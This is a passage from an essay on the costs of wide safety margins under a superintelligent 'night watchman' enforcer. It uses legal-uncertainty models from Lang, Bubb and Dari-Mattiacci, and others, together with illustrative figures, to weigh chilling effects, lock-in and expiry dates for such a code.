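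It is also optimistic to assume that a wide margin halves the chance of an attempt. A terrorist who intends to cross the line will not keep a safety margin, while a careful university may keep a very wide one. Caution is more useful against accidents that neither the scientists nor the enforcer foresee, because the enforcer cannot protect against those.

### When the abandoned work would have reduced the danger

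Some of the work that people give up may itself prevent catastrophes. If that work would have lowered the risk by s, the condition becomes

(r − s) × H > C

Suppose that caution among virus laboratories lowers the chance of a deadly pandemic by 0.02 percentage points by preventing accidents, but also ends vaccine research and flu surveillance that would have lowered it by 0.03 points. The caution then raises the risk by 0.01 points overall, a loss of $100 billion at the American figure, not counting the other benefits of the research.

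If s is larger than r, a worse catastrophe (a higher H) makes the wide margin more harmful. The risk of extinction therefore does not settle whether the margin is justified.

Nobody has measured r or s for any existing rule, but the concern is realistic. The 2014 pause on virus research stopped some flu surveillance, and Casadevall and Relman suggested that restrictions on dangerous pathogens might hold back countermeasures. A superintelligent enforcer could reduce s by doing some of the protective work itself, but it would have less reason to do so for ordinary diseases, which its mandate might not cover.

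### Can an unclear line pick out the right projects to drop?

The loss from caution also depends on who holds back. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, showed that an uncertain legal boundary can deter the least valuable acts while more valuable ones still go ahead.

Lang's main example is a European Union competition rule that exempts exclusive dealing and similar agreements from a ban if the firms' market shares are below 30%. A firm may know its own share, but the authority's estimate depends on how it defines the market and measures sales. If the authority measured perfectly, a firm with a 25% share would go ahead with an agreement however little it gained, and one with a 35% share would hold back however much it stood to gain. When the estimate is uncertain, the smaller firm may decide that a small gain isn't worth the risk of a penalty, while the larger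 firm may take the risk for a large one.

In the model, a firm acts if its private benefit b exceeds the expected penalty:

b > π × P(σ)

Here π is a fixed penalty, σ is the scale of the act, and P(σ) is the chance that the authority judges the act to be over the line.

One of Lang's numerical examples has a penalty of 600, private benefits spread evenly between 0 and 600, and harm that on average equals σ. With perfect measurement, the best place for the line is 300. That line still leads to two outcomes that are bad for society. A firm that gains 50 by doing 250 of harm goes ahead, and a firm that would gain 550 by doing 350 of harm does not.

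Now suppose the authority's estimate can be wrong by up to 300 in either direction, with every error equally likely. An act that does 250 of harm has a 250 in 600 chance of a penalty, so its expected penalty is 250. For an act that does 350 of harm, the expected penalty is 350. Each firm's expected penalty now equals the harm it would do, and both make the right choice. Welfare rises by about 30%. The match is exact only because of the numbers Lang chose, but the general result is that some uncertainty helps.

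Calfee and Craswell reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they assumed that every firm gains the same amount from a given act and took the position of the line as given. In Lang's model, firms' gains differ, and the authority puts the line in the best place. The firms are risk-neutral and know both their own benefits and the scale of their activity, while the authority sees only a noisy estimate of that scale.

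Even then, Lang shows only that uncertainty helps up to a limit. When every error is equally likely and the spread of private benefits is the same at every scale, the limit is

(π − κ)/(2γ)

where κ is the cost of imposing the penalty and γ is the rate at which harm rises with scale. In the example, κ is 0 and γ is 1, so the limit is 300. If harm rose ten times as fast, the limit would be 30. When a small step past the line makes a catastrophe much more likely, there is very little room for useful vagueness.

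If an overwhelming power blocked projects instead of fining them, the screen would still work as long as developers stood to lose similar amounts. Under the earlier threshold, a developer drops a project once the chance of a block exceeds G/(G + S), where G is the gain if the project goes ahead and S is the loss if it is blocked. If a block would cost every developer 50, one with 10 to gain drops out at a 17% chance of a block, while one with 450 to gain carries on up to 90%. But larger projects usually cost more, so their developers have more to lose. If one developer would gain 10 or lose 5 and another would gain 450 or lose 225, both drop out at 67%, and uncertainty no longer separates them.

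A more serious problem is that firms in the model weigh only their own benefits. A company that expects a small profit from a vaccine will drop it, however much patients need it, while a government that expects a large military advantage from a project will go ahead. If the enforcer were trying to prevent catastrophes, the screen would favour whoever had the most to gain personally. Lang's result depends on no one else benefiting much.

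A superintelligence might not need the screen. The authority Lang describes relies on uncertainty because it cannot see what each project is worth, but an enforcer that could estimate both benefits and risks could approve the projects it wanted. Lang does not recommend writing vague laws on purpose, and warns that legal uncertainty may make an authority less accountable and lead firms to waste money on gathering evidence. The lack of accountability is much more dangerous if nobody can resist the authority.

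### One standard for people who differ

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) showed in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* how a vague standard can lead people to take different amounts of care, even though the same standard applies to everyone.

The "reasonable person" standard in accident law requires the care that suits someone of average ability. In one numerical example, x units of care cost a person cx and leave an expected harm of 1/x, so the best amount of care is 1/√c. The average c is 1, so the law requires 1 unit. A skilled person with a c of 0.25 should take 2 units, and a clumsy person with a c of 2.25 should take about 0.67. If both know the law, both take exactly 1. The skilled person has no reason to do more, and the clumsy person finds it cheaper to meet the standard than to pay for accidents. Only people with a c above 4 take less care than the standard requires and pay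 for the accidents they cause.

Uncertainty changes this in two ways. First, extra care keeps reducing the chance of liability, so people who find care easy take more of it than people who find it hard. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel. Second, people who do not know what is average judge it by their own abilities, which is the projection channel. A driver with quick reactions may assume that most drivers have them and that the law expects a lot, while a slower driver may assume that it expects less. Both guesses are rational and lead people towards the care that suits them.

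A little random uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents and care because it encourages people to take more care than the standard requires. A moderate amount brings that total almost down to its lowest possible level, and a large amount raises it above its starting level. In Lang's model, by contrast, even a little uncertainty helps. An enforcer would need to know a good deal about the people it governs before relying on either pattern. In the published version of the article, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) conclude that uncertainty worsens incentives for people with middling costs of care and improves them for people with very low or very high costs, so the overall effect depends on how many people are in each group.

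The smoothing channel is weak when penalties are overwhelming. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci assume that careless people pay only for the harm they cause, but the railway example has a fixed penalty of 100. With the line somewhere between 4 and 6, the railway stays at 4. A railway that profited five times as much from the same risk would also stay at 4, although its best level would be above 8, so the uncertainty only moves everyone to a stricter line.

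Projection could survive under such a penalty, because people would still have different ideas of where the line is. But where a catastrophe is possible, it might lead the people who take the greatest risks to keep the narrowest margins. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a ban on "abnormally dangerous" activities, where people judge what is normal by what they do themselves. A laboratory that handles lethal viruses every day may think its risks ordinary, and so keep a narrower margin than a laboratory that has never handled one. Self-serving beliefs about the law would add to the problem.

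### Losses that last as long as the enforcer

A wide safety margin causes losses every year, but it may also provide protection every year. Its permanence counts against it when the danger fades but the caution remains. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman expects danger to follow roughly this pattern, with a chaotic and frightening period around the first artificial superintelligence and a wiser, more secure humanity later.

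Suppose that caution costs $100 billion a year in lost projects and at first lowers the yearly risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, worth $200 billion at the American figure. If that benefit halves every ten years while the cost stays the same, the caution stops being worthwhile after a decade. Over fifty years, it would cost $5 trillion and provide protection worth about $2.9 trillion.

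Some losses could also change the whole future. Forethought's essay approximates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of getting through this century without losing nearly everything, and F is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best we could achieve. Its illustrative figures of 80% for S and 10% for F give a product of 8%. If a wide margin raised S to 81% but permanently closed off enough worthwhile possibilities to lower F to 9.8%, the product would fall to about 7.9%, and the margin would do more harm than good.

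The figures are guesses, but in all three pairs of values that Forethought considers reasonable, a point of F is worth 1.3 to 99 times as much as a point of S. The essay also assumes that almost all value lies in the distant future. On that view, a small permanent restriction matters far more than a ten-year delay to a vaccine, which hardly matters in itself. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would reverse those priorities and accept a wide margin more readily, as long as they still got the vaccine.

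### If nobody approaches the line

Safety margins can also prolong the uncertainty that leads firms to keep them. Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, models a court that does not know how harmful a nuisance is and can learn only from the cases it hears. When a firm does something the law has not yet classified, the court examines the evidence and rules on the firm's conduct. As the law develops, firms have less reason to make controversial choices, so the court eventually stops hearing cases about them. The law then stops changing with some questions still open, and its rules may be inefficient.

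*Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023) is more hopeful. In their model, the law converges on the best rule, and it does so faster when people adjust to earlier rulings, because more of the cases then bring new information. But if analysing cases takes effort, the judge stops learning early and decides some of them wrongly. Adjustment presumably helps only if people keep bringing new questions, since the court learns nothing if they avoid the uncertain zone altogether, as the railway facing a fixed penalty does.

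A superintelligent enforcer could explain its rules without waiting for cases, but it might still need experience to learn what is dangerous. For example, if Forethought's rule stops people from launching even a slow probe without a nightwatchman, it could be hard to find out which probes are harmless.

Even where a test is lawful, each laboratory would rather let another go first, a problem that Lang also notes. Suppose a test would cost one laboratory 60 and give 50 laboratories information worth 5 to each. The information is worth 250 in total, but no laboratory would spend 60 to get its own 5. The enforcer could produce the information by paying for the test and supervising it, so that no laboratory would have to take the risk of going first.

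One of Neyman's readers suggests another way to learn, which is to give several night watchmen separate territories and let people move between them. Some watchmen would be laxer than others, so people could compare the downsides of each level of strictness. This would be a reasonable way to learn about dangers that stay within one territory, but a poor way to learn about an engineered virus that might kill everyone.

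### Can the code stay narrow and temporary?

Forethought concedes that a broad code could hold back moral and social progress, and is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. But rogue actors could get around a code that was too minimal, or rewrite one that was too easy to change. Forethought would therefore settle on a final version only after careful reflection.

Chilling effects would make bad rules harder to correct. For example, colonists who feared breaking the ban on astronomical suffering might refuse to create any new kind of digital mind, including happy ones, so nobody would learn which kinds could suffer. A software fault shared by every nightwatchman could also block harmless projects everywhere at once. Forethought suggests varying the designs, but admits that having more designs increases the chance that one is flawed and lets a colony destroy its neighbours.

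In response to worries about lock-in, Forethought says its code would cover only the gravest harms. It contrasts this with imposing one vision of the good on the whole universe or letting a wise AI make all the important decisions, and thinks its scheme may be close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. This is a good answer to the charge that the code forbids too much, but a weaker one to the problem of chilling, because even a short list of prohibitions can be vague, and people may avoid permitted conduct that is close to each one.

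The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star system and, ideally, the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance. But the wait would presumably last billions of years, and later generations would inherit a civilisation shaped by what their ancestors had been afraid to try. Forethought acknowledges that the nightwatchmen would no longer prevent suffering once they switched off.

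Neyman intends the night watchman as a transition. But requiring a consensus to retire it gives each major power a veto, so one power that benefited from the arrangement could keep it going indefinitely.

An expiry date would reverse that veto. A rule stricter than the known danger required, such as the one covering slow probes, could lapse after fifty years unless the major powers agreed to renew it. If they failed to agree, they might lose a rule they still needed, so expiry dates are safer for dangers that people can test on a small scale in the meantime than for those where no one would survive the first failure, such as a physics experiment that might destroy the universe.
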